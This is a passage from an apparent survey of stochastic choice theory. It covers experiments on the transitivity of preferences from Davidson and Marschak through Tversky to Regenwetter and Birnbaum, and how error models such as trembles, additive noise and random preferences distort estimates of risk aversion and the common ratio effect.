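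To test *transitivity of alternatives*, they paired three gambles in all three possible ways. From this list they used −17 or 31 cents, −6 or 24 cents, and 5 or 13 cents. A response is *cyclical* if a student chooses the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

To test *transitivity of utility intervals*, they used three cards on which each choice compares two steps in utility.

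| If the student takes | over | this step is at least as large | as this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5¢ or 13¢ | −6¢ or 24¢ | −6¢ to 5¢ | 13¢ to 24¢ |
| 24¢ or 31¢ | 13¢ or 38¢ | 13¢ to 24¢ | 31¢ to 38¢ |
| −6¢ or 38¢ | 5¢ or 31¢ | 31¢ to 38¢ | −6¢ to 5¢ |

Always taking the gamble in the first column again forms a cycle, this time among steps instead of gambles. Each list gave two triples for alternatives and two for intervals, so each student answered 76 triples of each kind, with some cards counting towards both.

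### From single choices to transitivity

A single cycle does not refute stochastic transitivity. If the three probabilities follow Luce's rule and are 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881, the student will still produce a cycle about 13 per cent of the time, because on any one occasion she may pick the less valuable option. Davidson and Marschak compare the problem to judging whether a machine makes biased coins when one can toss each coin only once. The proportion of heads across the coins is evidence about the machine, even though no single toss can show whether its coin is biased.

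They therefore worked out how many cycles to expect. Three answers can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so someone who answers at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time. For the other cases, they assumed that a student's probability triples were spread evenly over all the combinations the hypothesis allows.

| Probabilities spread evenly over | Chance of a cycle | Cycles expected in 76 triples |
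|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 25% | 19 |
| Combinations with weak transitivity | 18.75% | 14.25 |
| Combinations with strong transitivity | 13.75% | 10.45 |

They would accept weak transitivity for a student with fewer than 17 cycles and strong transitivity for one with fewer than 15. They chose these limits so that wrongly accepting transitivity was about as likely as wrongly rejecting it. The chance of error was about 24 per cent for weak transitivity and 10 per cent for strong.

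The students averaged 7.9 cycles for alternatives and 8.1 for intervals, or between 10 and 11 per cent of the triples. Every student had fewer than the 19 expected from random answers. For each kind of triple, 15 of the 17 students met the limit for strong transitivity, though the two who failed were not the same pair each time. Davidson and Marschak accepted weak transitivity for everyone, but one student had 17 cycles for intervals, slightly more than their own limit allows.

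These counts are good evidence against random choice and weaker evidence for strong transitivity. Davidson and Marschak conceded that the even spread was arbitrary. They used it to test each form of transitivity only against the hypothesis that all combinations are possible, never against the other form. A low count may mean only that the students were decisive. For example, a student with P(a,b) = 0.95, P(b,c) = 0.95 and P(a,c) = 0.90 violates strong transitivity, but she would produce a cycle only about 9 per cent of the time and would very probably pass.

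Cycles were more common when the gambles had similar average payouts, as one would expect if they came from choices the subjects found close. On triples where the average payouts of the gambles on each card differed by no more than half a cent, 20 per cent of responses were cyclical, compared with about 9 per cent on the other triples.

### Simpler explanations

A student could also avoid cycles by always taking the gamble with the smaller spread between its outcomes, or by always taking the one with the larger spread. Bob, who gives the better outcome of an even-chance gamble a weight of only 0.1, would nearly always take the smaller spread and so would pass both tests, although he does not maximise expected utility. A student who always took the gamble with the higher average payout could have at most six cycles.

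None of the seventeen students followed any of these policies throughout. To see which theory predicted best, Davidson and Marschak looked at triples in which the third answer could complete a cycle, given the first two. Their stochastic theory predicts that the student will usually avoid the cycle.

| Prediction for the third choice | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids a cycle | 1,213 | 273 | 81.6% |
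| Takes the higher average payout | 939 | 361 | 72.2% |
| Follows her usual taste for larger or smaller spreads | 1,026 | 460 | 69.0% |

The stochastic theory beat the spread policy for every student and the payout policy for all but two. But it had an advantage, because it used two answers that the student had just given about the same gambles or steps, whereas the payout policy used none of her answers. The prediction for alternatives also requires only that she rank the gambles in some order. A student who ranked them by a mixture of average payout and spread would avoid cycles just as well as one who maximised expected utility.

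The students became more consistent with practice. Cycles made up 13.4 per cent of responses in the first session, 11.2 per cent in the second and 7.4 per cent in the third. No card appeared twice, so the students cannot have been repeating remembered answers. Davidson and Marschak suggested that they had learned to choose transitively. Some students also learned to favour the higher average payout, but that change came mainly between the first and second sessions, while the number of cycles fell most between the second and third.

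## Telling intransitive preferences from noisy answers, 1969 to the 2010s

Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c, and then c over a. Her preference may really be circular, or one of the three answers may have been a slip. If it is circular, no utilities fit it, because they would have to satisfy u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a). Davidson and Marschak had asked each student each question only once, so they could not tell whether any particular cycle was real. The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles that would recur when he repeated the questions.

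### Tversky's gambles

Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but does not trust small differences in test scores. If two applicants' IQs differ by more than 3 points, he chooses the one with the higher IQ. Otherwise he chooses the more experienced one. Suppose applicants a, b and c have IQs of 100, 102 and 104, and a is the most experienced and c the least. The employer chooses a over b and b over c, but c over a. Tversky called this kind of rule a *lexicographic semiorder*.

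Tversky built five gambles to encourage people to use such a rule. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so gamble e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to see. He expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

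Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who took the larger prize in most of the neighbouring pairs but preferred gamble e to gamble a. In each of five weekly sessions, these eight answered all ten pairs four times. Tversky mixed in irrelevant gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember.

Subject 1 chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the expected direction, and Tversky's statistical test rejected this condition for five. In an interview, one student described the rule almost exactly. He was asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, and he did not think so but was not sure.

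Because Tversky selected his subjects, the experiment cannot show how common cycles are, and he did not claim it could. A bigger problem was that he used the ordinary chi-square distribution, which does not generally apply when a hypothesis consists of inequalities and the best-fitting probabilities lie at their limits. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the analysis in 1985 with the correct distribution, and only one student's violation remained significant. A Bayesian analysis in 2005 again supported Tversky's conclusion, but it did not allow for the possibility that the students' preferences varied.

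### Three rankings that look like a cycle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong test even when the statistics are correct. Their example is an academic who meets a student three days a week at one of three places. Each time, she is offered two of the places and picks the one nearer to where she has been teaching. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking of the three places changes.

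| Day | Ranking, nearest first | a over b? | b over c? | c over a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | a, b, c | yes | yes | no |
| Wednesday | b, c, a | no | yes | yes |
| Friday | c, a, b | yes | no | yes |

If the student offers each pair equally often on each day, P(a,b) = P(b,c) = P(c,a) = 2/3. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires P(a,c) to be at least ½, because P(a,c) is only 1/3. Yet her ranking is transitive every day, since distances cannot be circular.

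Weak stochastic transitivity is a reasonable test for someone with one fixed ranking who sometimes errs. Regenwetter and his co-authors instead test a *random-preference model*, in which the chooser may have a different ranking at each choice but always follows it without error. In any ranking, at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" can be true. However the rankings are mixed, the three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2. Since P(c,a) = 1 − P(a,c), this gives the *triangle inequality*:

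P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) ≤ 1.

The academic just satisfies the triangle inequality, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague who picks a over b and b over c 90 per cent of the time, but a over c only 70 per cent, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but fails the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1. A mixture of rankings could produce his first two percentages only if he picked a over c at least 80 per cent of the time.

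Conversely, with up to five options, if forced-choice probabilities satisfy the inequality for every triple, some mixture of rankings produces all of them. Five gambles give 20 distinct inequalities to check.

### A reanalysis and a new experiment

Tversky's Subject 1 chose a over c 70 per cent of the time, c over e 60 per cent and a over e 15 per cent, so his total is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.15 = 1.15, above the triangle inequality's limit of 1. He broke six of the 20 inequalities, but by small enough margins that chance could explain all six together (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one inequality. Only one did so significantly, though another's p-value rounded to 0.05. This is weak evidence of circular preferences in a group selected as likely to show them.

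For their own experiment, they recruited 18 undergraduates without screening them. Each student made 818 choices in one session, including 20 for every pair within three sets of five gambles. Choices between other gambles separated the repetitions of each pair. One set updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars, another gave every gamble the same average payout of $8.80, and the third offered prizes such as films and coffee.

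| Gambles | Students who broke an inequality | Students who did so significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, updated | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Equal average payouts | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Non-cash prizes | 6 of 18 | 0 |

Both significant results came from the same student. With 54 data sets and a 5 per cent error rate, chance alone could produce two or three such results. The test rejected the model in 76.6 per cent of simulations based on choice probabilities picked at random from those the model forbids, so it was strong enough to find violations. But this figure is an average over every kind of violation, and the test might miss mild cycles of Tversky's kind more often.

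Counting cycles, as Davidson and Marschak did, would have led to different conclusions. A chooser who draws one of the academic's three rankings at random before each question picks a over b, b over c and c over a with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and gives all three opposite answers with probability 1/27. She therefore produces a cycle a third of the time, more often than someone who answers at random. In the new experiment, the two data sets that significantly violated the model contained 29 and 46 cycles, while one that fitted it acceptably contained 55. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that people who choose by a partly random procedure can also produce few cycles, so a low count does not prove that someone has a fixed ranking and makes occasional mistakes.

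### What choice proportions leave out

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that weak stochastic transitivity can mislead, but thinks the triangle inequality can too. Suppose two people each answer the same three questions in 99 rounds. The table, slightly simplified from his example, shows how often each person gives each set of answers.

| Answers in one round | First person | Second person |
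|---|---|---|
| Follow the ranking a, b, c | 33 | 0 |
| Follow the ranking b, c, a | 33 | 0 |
| Follow the ranking c, a, b | 33 | 0 |
| a over b, b over c, c over a | 0 | 66 |
| b over a, c over b, a over c | 0 | 33 |

Both people pick a over b in 66 of the 99 rounds, b over c in 66, and c over a in 66, so both pass the triangle inequality. Choice proportions therefore cannot distinguish the first person, who never gives a cyclical set of answers, from the second, who always does.

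Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test assumes that every answer is an independent draw. If so, the proportions determine how often each set of answers occurs, and recording the sets adds no information. Birnbaum's *true-and-error model* assumes instead that a person's true preferences, which may be circular, stay the same within a block of questions but can change between blocks. It also assumes that each answer has a probability e, below one half, of being an error, and that errors are independent.

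To estimate e, the experimenter asks the same question twice in a block. The two answers differ only if exactly one is an error, so

probability of a reversal = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

If people answer 18 per cent of repeated questions differently the second time, the error rate e is 0.1. Someone with this error rate who truly prefers a to b to c will pick a over b, b over c and c over a with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8 per cent. If she answers all three questions twice in a block, she will give that cycle both times in only about 0.7 per cent of blocks. Someone whose true preferences form that cycle will give it both times in about 53 per cent of blocks, since this takes six answers without error. A cycle repeated within a block is therefore much better evidence of a circular preference than a cycle that appears once.

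In Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, 327 people chose twice between gambles like Tversky's, with prizes a hundred times larger. For one pair, 181 people took the safer gamble both times, 75 took the riskier one both times and 71 changed their answer. So 2e(1 − e) = 71/327, and e is about 0.12. Of all 654 answers, 66 per cent were for the safer gamble. If p is the share of people who truly prefer it, then

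0.66 = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,

which makes p about 0.72.

If the answers had been independent, about 146 people would have changed their answer instead of 71. Birnbaum takes this as evidence for his model, but differences in taste between people would also make the two answers agree more often than independence predicts, even if each person drew a new preference every time. The model's good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Once e and p have been fitted, the only thing left to test is whether people change from safe to risky as often as from risky to safe. The numbers were 40 and 31, which are close enough to be consistent with the model.

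Birnbaum and Regenwetter largely agree about Tversky. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that only 1 per cent of people had truly circular preferences among three of these gambles, and Birnbaum finds very little evidence for cycles of Tversky's kind in the new experiment. Birnbaum and Regenwetter disagree mainly about how to test for such cycles.

### Are repeated answers independent?

Birnbaum looked for signs of dependence in Regenwetter and colleagues' own data. For 15 of their 18 students, rounds of answers were less alike the further apart they were, which should not happen if every answer comes from the same unchanging distribution. He also reported that a few people in another experiment followed one ranking perfectly for at least two rounds of 20 choices, and later the exact opposite ranking for at least two. Someone who draws a new ranking for every question would almost never do this.

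Birnbaum also singles out Participant 4 in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment. Choosing among updated versions of Tversky's gambles, this student chose c over b 80 per cent of the time, d over c 85 per cent and e over d 90 per cent, but chose b over e 80 per cent of the time. In any ranking, at most three of these four preferences can hold, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 3, but the observed proportions add up to 3.35. The student gave all four answers in 12 of the 20 rounds. Birnbaum puts the probability of this at 0.008 or less if the preferences were transitive and the answers independent, but he picked these four gambles after seeing the data and concedes that the cycle may not be real.

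Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, point out in *Reply* that the statistical test of the triangle inequality requires independence, but the inequality itself does not. They checked independence by counting how often each student switched between successive answers to the same question. If answers are independent, someone who chooses each option half the time should switch about 9.5 times in 20 answers. About 3 per cent of 540 such tests gave a significant result, no more than chance would produce. However, 20 answers give little power to detect gradual change, and this check considers each question separately, whereas Birnbaum compared whole rounds.

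They also criticise two further tests of independence that Birnbaum published in 2012. When they simulated independent answers, the tests gave false alarms 4.2 to 6.4 per cent of the time, against an intended 5 per cent. No student failed either test on all three sets of gambles, even though the sets were interleaved in the same session. But on each set, each test flagged four to six of the 18 students, when false alarms should account for about one. Cha and colleagues accept that there may be small departures from independence, but doubt that these would much affect the original conclusions.

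To see whether students had needed time to settle down, they dropped the first four answers to every question and retested the triangle inequalities. The overall result hardly changed, but Participant 4's violation became significant, with p falling from 0.14 to 0.01.

They object to analysing whole rounds mainly because it needs far more data. Five gambles make ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and each student gave only 20. They also show that a true-and-error model with one fixed true preference confuses transitive and intransitive choosers just as the triangle inequality does. This result does not refute the version in which true preferences can change between blocks.

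### Data that could decide

To compare the two approaches, an experimenter could ask one person about three gambles in many separate blocks, asking each question twice per block. Three gambles form three pairs, which allow only eight possible sets of answers if each question is asked once and 64 if it is asked twice, so a few hundred blocks would give usable frequencies.

Suppose the person prefers a to b two thirds of the time. If she draws a new ranking for every question and follows it without error, two answers to the same question will differ 44 per cent of the time, whether they come from the same block or different ones. If she instead keeps one ranking throughout each block, draws a new one for the next, and has an error rate of 0.1, the answers will differ 18 per cent of the time within a block and 46 per cent between blocks. Regenwetter and colleagues asked each question only once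 per round, so their data do not allow this comparison.

If a participant repeats an answer because she remembers it, the experimenter will underestimate her error rate and may mistake a repeated slip for a true preference. Asking unrelated questions between repetitions should help, but Birnbaum doubts that even 75 of them guarantee that the answers are independent.

The choice of gambles also matters, because people may have circular preferences only among certain options. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around a paradox in which each of three lotteries will probably pay more than the next, and the third more than the first. For example, suppose lottery a is equally likely to pay $2, $4 or $9, lottery b $1, $6 or $8, and lottery c $3, $5 or $7. Then a has a 5/9 chance of paying more than b, b has the same chance of paying more than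 c, and c has the same chance of paying more than a. Anyone who always picks the lottery that will probably pay more will therefore choose in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference among their lotteries, even after they considered explanations based on transitive preferences and random variation.

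## Models of choice error and what they can identify, 1963 to 2026

Birnbaum and Regenwetter disagreed about whether answers vary because people make mistakes or because their preferences change. They only wanted to know whether the preferences were transitive, so they did not have to estimate utilities. Economists who measure a person's risk aversion have to estimate utilities, and the estimates depend on where they assume the errors come from. They mostly use one of three models, or a mixture. All three can be combined with expected utility, but they differ in where the randomness enters.

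### Three places for the randomness

In 1994 David Harless and Colin Camerer used the simplest of the three. The chooser has one fixed utility function, but with probability t she *trembles* and answers at random. If a has the higher expected utility, then

P(a,b) = 1 − t/2,

because half of her random answers are right by luck. With t = 0.2 she takes the better option 90 per cent of the time, however much better it is. Birnbaum's true-and-error model contains the same kind of error, with e equal to t/2.

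John Hey and Chris Orme, also in 1994, added noise to the difference in expected utility:

P(a,b) = F((EU(a) − EU(b)) / σ).

F is an S-shaped curve that equals ½ when the difference is zero, and σ is the *noise scale*. If F is the logistic curve, this is Luce's rule applied to gambles. Errors are now common when the options are close and become rare as the difference grows.

The third model makes the utility function itself random. Gary Becker, Morris DeGroot and Marschak described such a model in 1963, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden took it up again in 1995, and Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave axioms for it in 2006. At each choice the chooser draws a utility function and follows it without error, so

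P(a,b) = the probability of drawing a utility function for which EU(a) > EU(b).

Suppose a person can choose between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or $10. If she values every dollar equally, she takes the gamble, which pays $55 on average. If her utility is the logarithm of the payout, she takes the $40. If she draws the logarithmic utility for 70 per cent of her choices and the linear one for the rest, she takes the sure amount 70 per cent of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues' mixture of rankings is a looser version of this model because its rankings need not come from expected utility.

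The models differ most clearly on easy questions. In Suppes and Walsh's absurd choice, one even-chance gamble pays 50 or −45 cents and the other pays 45 or −50 cents, so the first pays more whatever happens. The table compares this pair with two gambles that are almost equally good on average, neither of which dominates the other. For the first two models, it assumes that every cent is worth the same to the chooser.

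| Model | Takes the dominant gamble | Takes the slightly better of two close gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Tremble, t = 0.2 | 90% | 90% |
| Additive logistic noise, σ = 10 cents | 62% | just over 50% |
| Random preferences | 100% | the share of draws that favour it |

The last entry can be far from 50 per cent. Suppose 70 per cent of the draws slightly favour option a and the other 30 per cent strongly favour option b. The two options may then be equally good on average, yet she chooses option a 70 per cent of the time.

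None of the three models is satisfactory alone. A tremble cannot explain why Mosteller and Nogee's subjects accepted a bet more often as the prize rose, or why Davidson and Marschak found more cycles among gambles with similar payouts. Additive noise treats the absurd pair like any other pair whose averages differ by 5 cents, although people can see at once which gamble is better. Random preferences allow no mistakes on that pair, so a single mistake refutes the model. Researchers who use random preferences therefore often add a tremble, which adds a parameter to estimate.

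A good fit is also weak evidence that the chooser has a stable preference. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) imagine a politician who tosses a coin each time the same issue comes up to decide whether to speak as a republican or a socialist. A random-preference model fits his choices perfectly. They also pooled the data of Tversky and of Regenwetter and colleagues, and found that 4 of the 26 students violated weak stochastic transitivity even though a random-preference model fit their choices. Trembles are ambiguous too. If t is 1, the chooser takes each option half the time, but someone who is indifferent between all the options might do the same. On Ok and Tserenjigmid's index of rationality, more trembling lowers a person's score up to a threshold and raises it beyond that.

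### Noise or curvature

Researchers have most often estimated risk aversion with the additive-noise model, which has an easily missed flaw. In the earlier choice between $40 and an even chance of $100 or $10, the $40 is worth 3.689 and the gamble 3.454 under log utility. If the noise is logistic with scale 0.1, the difference of 0.235 is 2.35 times the noise scale, so the chooser takes the $40 about 91 per cent of the time.

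Consider a second person, whose utility is u(x) = −1/x. She is more averse to risk than the first, since she would accept $18.18 for sure in place of the gamble, while the first person would require $31.62. She should therefore prefer the $40 more strongly. But for her the $40 has a utility of −0.025 and the gamble −0.055, a difference of only 0.03, so the model predicts that she will take the $40 about 57 per cent of the time.

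Both utility functions belong to the family with *constant relative risk aversion*, or CRRA, which economists use more than almost any other. Its members have the form

u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ),

where a higher ρ means more aversion to risk. The function −1/x has ρ = 2, and the logarithm takes the place of the formula at ρ = 1. The next table follows the same choice as ρ rises and the noise scale stays at 0.1.

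| ρ | Sure sum as good as the gamble | How often the model predicts the $40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | $39.64 | 58% |
| 0.9 | $33.78 | 92% |
| 1 | $31.62 | 91% |
| 2 | $18.18 | 57% |
| 3 | $14.07 | 51% |

As ρ increases, the prediction rises, peaks a little below ρ = 1, and then falls towards 50 per cent. According to the model, an extremely cautious person chooses almost at random.

The cause is that the unit of utility is arbitrary. A noise scale of 0.1 is measured in these units, and nothing makes one person's unit equal to another's. Going from $10 to $100 adds 2.3 units for a chooser with logarithmic utility but only 0.09 for one with −1/x utility. The same noise is therefore minor for the first chooser but larger than the entire utility difference between $10 and $100 for the second.

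An economist who sees only that someone chooses the sure $40 in 57 per cent of trials therefore cannot say how risk-averse she is. Her choices would fit ρ = 2 with a noise scale σ of 0.1, ρ = 0.65 with almost the same noise, or log utility with σ = 0.78. A second question that lowers the sure sum to $25 helps distinguish these cases, because the first person would take it 54 per cent of the time, the second almost never, and the third 43 per cent of the time. One or two answers would rule out the second. Separating the other two takes about 80 independent answers, the point at which the gap between 54 and 43 per cent reaches two standard errors. In practice, economists ask about many different gambles and estimate ρ and σ together, but the estimates are only as good as the assumed forms of the utility function and the noise.

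The noise scale is also a poor measure of how well someone understands a choice. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) models a chooser who receives an imperfect signal about which option is better, and shows that less random choices need not bring higher expected utility. Suppose one person knows only which of two wines is usually better, and always orders that one. Another person tastes both before ordering, and sometimes misjudges them. The taster's choices vary more, but she may well drink better wine on average.

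### The problem is general

Wilcox, who found this reversal in the 2000s, traces it in *Stochastically More Risk Averse* (2008) to a gap in the standard theory of risk aversion. The theory implies that if one person is indifferent between a safe gamble and a risky one, a more risk-averse person will prefer the safe one. The additive-noise model also requires the difference in utility to keep growing as risk aversion increases, which the theory does not guarantee.

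Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that the problem arises with both CRRA and the other standard family, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), in which adding the same sum to every payout leaves preferences unchanged. For any two gambles of which one is riskier, and any independent noise with the same distribution for both, there is a level of risk aversion beyond which the model predicts that people choose the riskier gamble more often as their risk aversion rises. In one example, the choice is between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10 per cent chance and $1 otherwise. A CRRA chooser is indifferent at about ρ = 0.19, but above 0.75 the logistic model predicts that the gamble becomes more popular as ρ rises. Raising the payoffs moves this turning point down towards 0.19, so the model makes the error over a wider range of risk aversion.

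This caps the estimates at the turning point, however cautious someone is, so the model will tend to underestimate the risk aversion of very risk-averse people. Apesteguia and Ballester compared estimates from an earlier experiment with 253 subjects. The average ρ was 0.66 with additive noise and 0.75 in a model where ρ itself was random. Among the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The gap is wider for these subjects, as expected from the theory, but nobody knows their true coefficients, so the comparison alone cannot show that the higher estimates are right.

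People differ in how noisy they are, but giving each person a separate noise scale does not solve the problem. In the example, reducing the scale to 0.01 for the −1/x chooser raises her rate of taking the $40 to 95 per cent, above the log chooser's 91. If the stakes are then tripled, the choice is between $120 and an even chance of $300 or $30. The log chooser's difference in utility is still 0.235, because differences in logarithms depend only on the ratios between sums, so the log chooser's rate stays at 91 per cent. The other chooser's difference shrinks to 0.01, and her rate falls to 73 per cent. With a still smaller noise scale, the same reversal occurs at higher stakes.

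Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, prove that this happens with any two different CRRA functions, or any two different CARA functions. In their example, Anne has a ρ of 0.8, and Bob has a ρ of 0.3 and noise with twice the variance of hers. The table shows how often each chooses the sure sum over an even-chance gamble with the same average.

| Sure sum | Gamble | Anne | Bob | Anne, stakes tripled | Bob, stakes tripled |
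|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10 | $4 or $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14 | $6 or $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

An economist who fitted the model to the choices at tripled stakes would still conclude that Anne is more risk-averse than Bob, although Bob took the sure sum more often every time.

Changing the shape of the noise curve doesn't help. Replacing the risky gamble with a small chance of playing it, and the safe option otherwise, shrinks both people's utility differences by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. When the differences are tiny, any smooth noise curve is practically a straight line, and only its slope matters. The ratio of the two people's slopes is fixed, but with CRRA the ratio of their utility differences grows without limit as the stakes rise, so it eventually exceeds the ratio of the slopes.

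Sung and Wincelberg extend this to noise that varies from one pair of options to another, provided that similar pairs have similar noise. Two utility functions, the first more risk-averse than the second, make reversals unavoidable exactly when the ratio of their second derivatives,

u″(x) for the less risk-averse person / u″(x) for the more risk-averse person,

has no upper limit. The second derivative measures how sharply the curve bends. For log x and −1/x the ratio is x/2, which grows for ever. Applying the noise to each gamble's equivalent in dollars, instead of its utility, fails for the same reason. It amounts to changing the noise scale smoothly from pair to pair, which the theorem already covers.

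The theorem doesn't imply that real people behave like this. Sung and Wincelberg cite a 2017 study by David Bruner that found the opposite of a reversal. When two options had the same average payoff, more risk-averse people chose the riskier one less often. If that is generally true, estimates from additive noise with CRRA will depend on the stakes the experimenter happened to use.

### Remedies and what they cost

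Wilcox's remedy is to measure utility separately for each pair of options. His *contextual utility* model divides the difference in expected utility by the range between the best and worst outcomes in the pair:

P(a,b) = F((EU(a) − EU(b)) / (σ × [u(best) − u(worst)])).

This has the same effect as giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. In the example, $10 becomes 0, $100 becomes 1, and the gamble is worth 0.5 to everyone. The $40 is worth 0.60 to the log chooser and 0.83 to the −1/x chooser. With σ = 0.1, they take the $40 about 74 and 97 per cent of the time, so the more risk-averse person now takes the safe option more often. The same holds for other amounts, because a more risk-averse person always gives a middle outcome a higher utility when the utilities of the two extremes are fixed.

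Hey and Orme's data give some support to the remedy. Wilcox reports that contextual utility explained their subjects' choices better than both constant additive noise and random preferences, and that its advantage was larger in prediction. This held with both expected utility and rank-dependent utility, a theory that replaces probabilities with decision weights. In a companion survey, *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk* (2008), he concludes that the choice of error model may matter far more for prediction than the choice between those two theories.

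Under contextual utility, however, the noise depends on outcomes that may hardly matter. If the gamble also offers a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million, the log chooser takes the $40 only about 55 per cent of the time instead of 74, though the gamble's expected utility has hardly changed. The −1/x chooser's rate falls only from about 97 to 95 per cent, because on her scale $1 million is worth little more than $100. The model also no longer guarantees strong stochastic transitivity, which relies on a constant noise scale. It still predicts that someone who values every cent equally will take the worse gamble in Suppes and Walsh's absurd pair 38 per cent of the time.

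Apesteguia and Ballester also point out that the model can fail with more than three outcomes. Suppose both options carry a 10 per cent chance of paying only $2. Otherwise the safer one pays $50 and the riskier one pays $10 or $90 with equal probability. Under contextual utility with σ = 0.1, the log chooser takes the safer option 77 per cent of the time, but the more cautious −1/x chooser takes it only 66 per cent of the time. The gap between $2 and $10 takes up most of the −1/x chooser's utility range, so the differences in utility between $10, $50 and $90 are small by comparison.

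This prediction is not obviously wrong. Without noise, the log chooser would give up as much as $1.97 from every payout of the safer option before switching to the riskier one. The −1/x chooser would give up only 78 cents, because her utility falls steeply as the $2 payout shrinks. So a person who is more risk-averse in the usual sense may care less about reducing one risk when another remains. Sung and Wincelberg report that Keffert and Schweizer (2024) use this kind of case to argue that a model should not have to rule out every reversal. The argument is weaker for the earlier example, where the safe option was a sure $40.

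Apesteguia and Ballester's own remedy is a random-preference model in which the coefficient ρ varies from choice to choice. Every CRRA chooser with ρ above about 0.64 prefers the $40 to the gamble, and every one below it prefers the gamble. If ρ has a logistic error of scale 0.5, then

P($40) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ρ − 0.64)/0.5)).

A person whose typical ρ is 1 takes the $40 about 67 per cent of the time, and a person whose typical ρ is 2 takes it about 94 per cent of the time. Raising the typical ρ never makes the safer option less likely, because it moves more of the draws above the threshold. Multiplying all the payouts by the same amount doesn't change these percentages, because the threshold stays at 0.64.

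Random-parameter models make some choices too certain. If the sure sum were $55, the gamble's average, everyone with a positive ρ would prefer it, so a person whose draws were all positive would take it every time, however careless she was. Adding a tremble allows for mistakes but makes them equally likely on every such pair, whether the extra risk is large or barely noticeable. Sung and Wincelberg also find that with three or more options, a random-parameter model can still give the more risk-averse person the riskier overall pattern of choices.

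They would rather keep additive noise and replace CRRA. They suggest, among other things, choosing two utility functions in advance, one more cautious than the other, and estimating how much weight each person gives to the more cautious one. If a man has log utility and a woman has utility that is half log x and half −1/x, with half his noise scale, then her utility difference in the $40 example, measured on his noise scale, is 0.235 from log x plus 0.03 from −1/x, or 0.265. She takes the $40 93 per cent of the time, and he takes it 91 per cent of the time. When the stakes triple, the −1/x term falls to 0.01, and she still takes the safe sum 92 per cent of the time. That term keeps shrinking as the stakes rise but never becomes negative.

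This removes the reversals that are unavoidable under CRRA, but noise can still cause others. If the two people had the same noise scale, she would take the $40 only 79 per cent of the time. The economist must also set upper and lower limits on people's caution beforehand. In a tremble model, the utility function doesn't affect reversals. The more risk-averse person takes the safer option more often as long as she trembles less, but the probability of an error again doesn't depend on how close the options are.

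### Noise and the Allais paradox

The error model also affects whether an experiment counts as evidence against expected utility. The Allais paradox described earlier has a simpler version, the *common ratio effect*. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people made these two choices.

| | Safer option | Riskier option | Took the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
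| First choice | A: 3,000 for sure | B: 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% |
| Second choice | C: 25% chance of 3,000 | D: 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% |

C and D are A and B with every chance of winning divided by four. If the utility of nothing is zero, an expected-utility maximiser prefers A to B when u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives the condition for preferring C to D, so a maximiser who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

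But if both choices are equally noisy, the noise has more effect on the second, where the difference in expected utility is also four times smaller. With logistic noise, someone who takes A 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Her odds of taking C are the fourth root of that, about 1.41 to 1, so she takes C only 59 per cent of the time. Loomes pointed out in 2005 that someone who maximises expected utility apart from her errors can therefore take the safer option much less often in the second choice.

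McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, concluded that little can be inferred about people's underlying preferences from the many published common ratio effects without strong assumptions about noise. Instead of choices, they proposed asking people for two valuations, namely the sure sum that is as good as B and the prize that, won with a 25 per cent chance, is as good as D. An expected-utility maximiser should give the same sum both times, because both chances of winning in the second question are a quarter of those in the first. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference.

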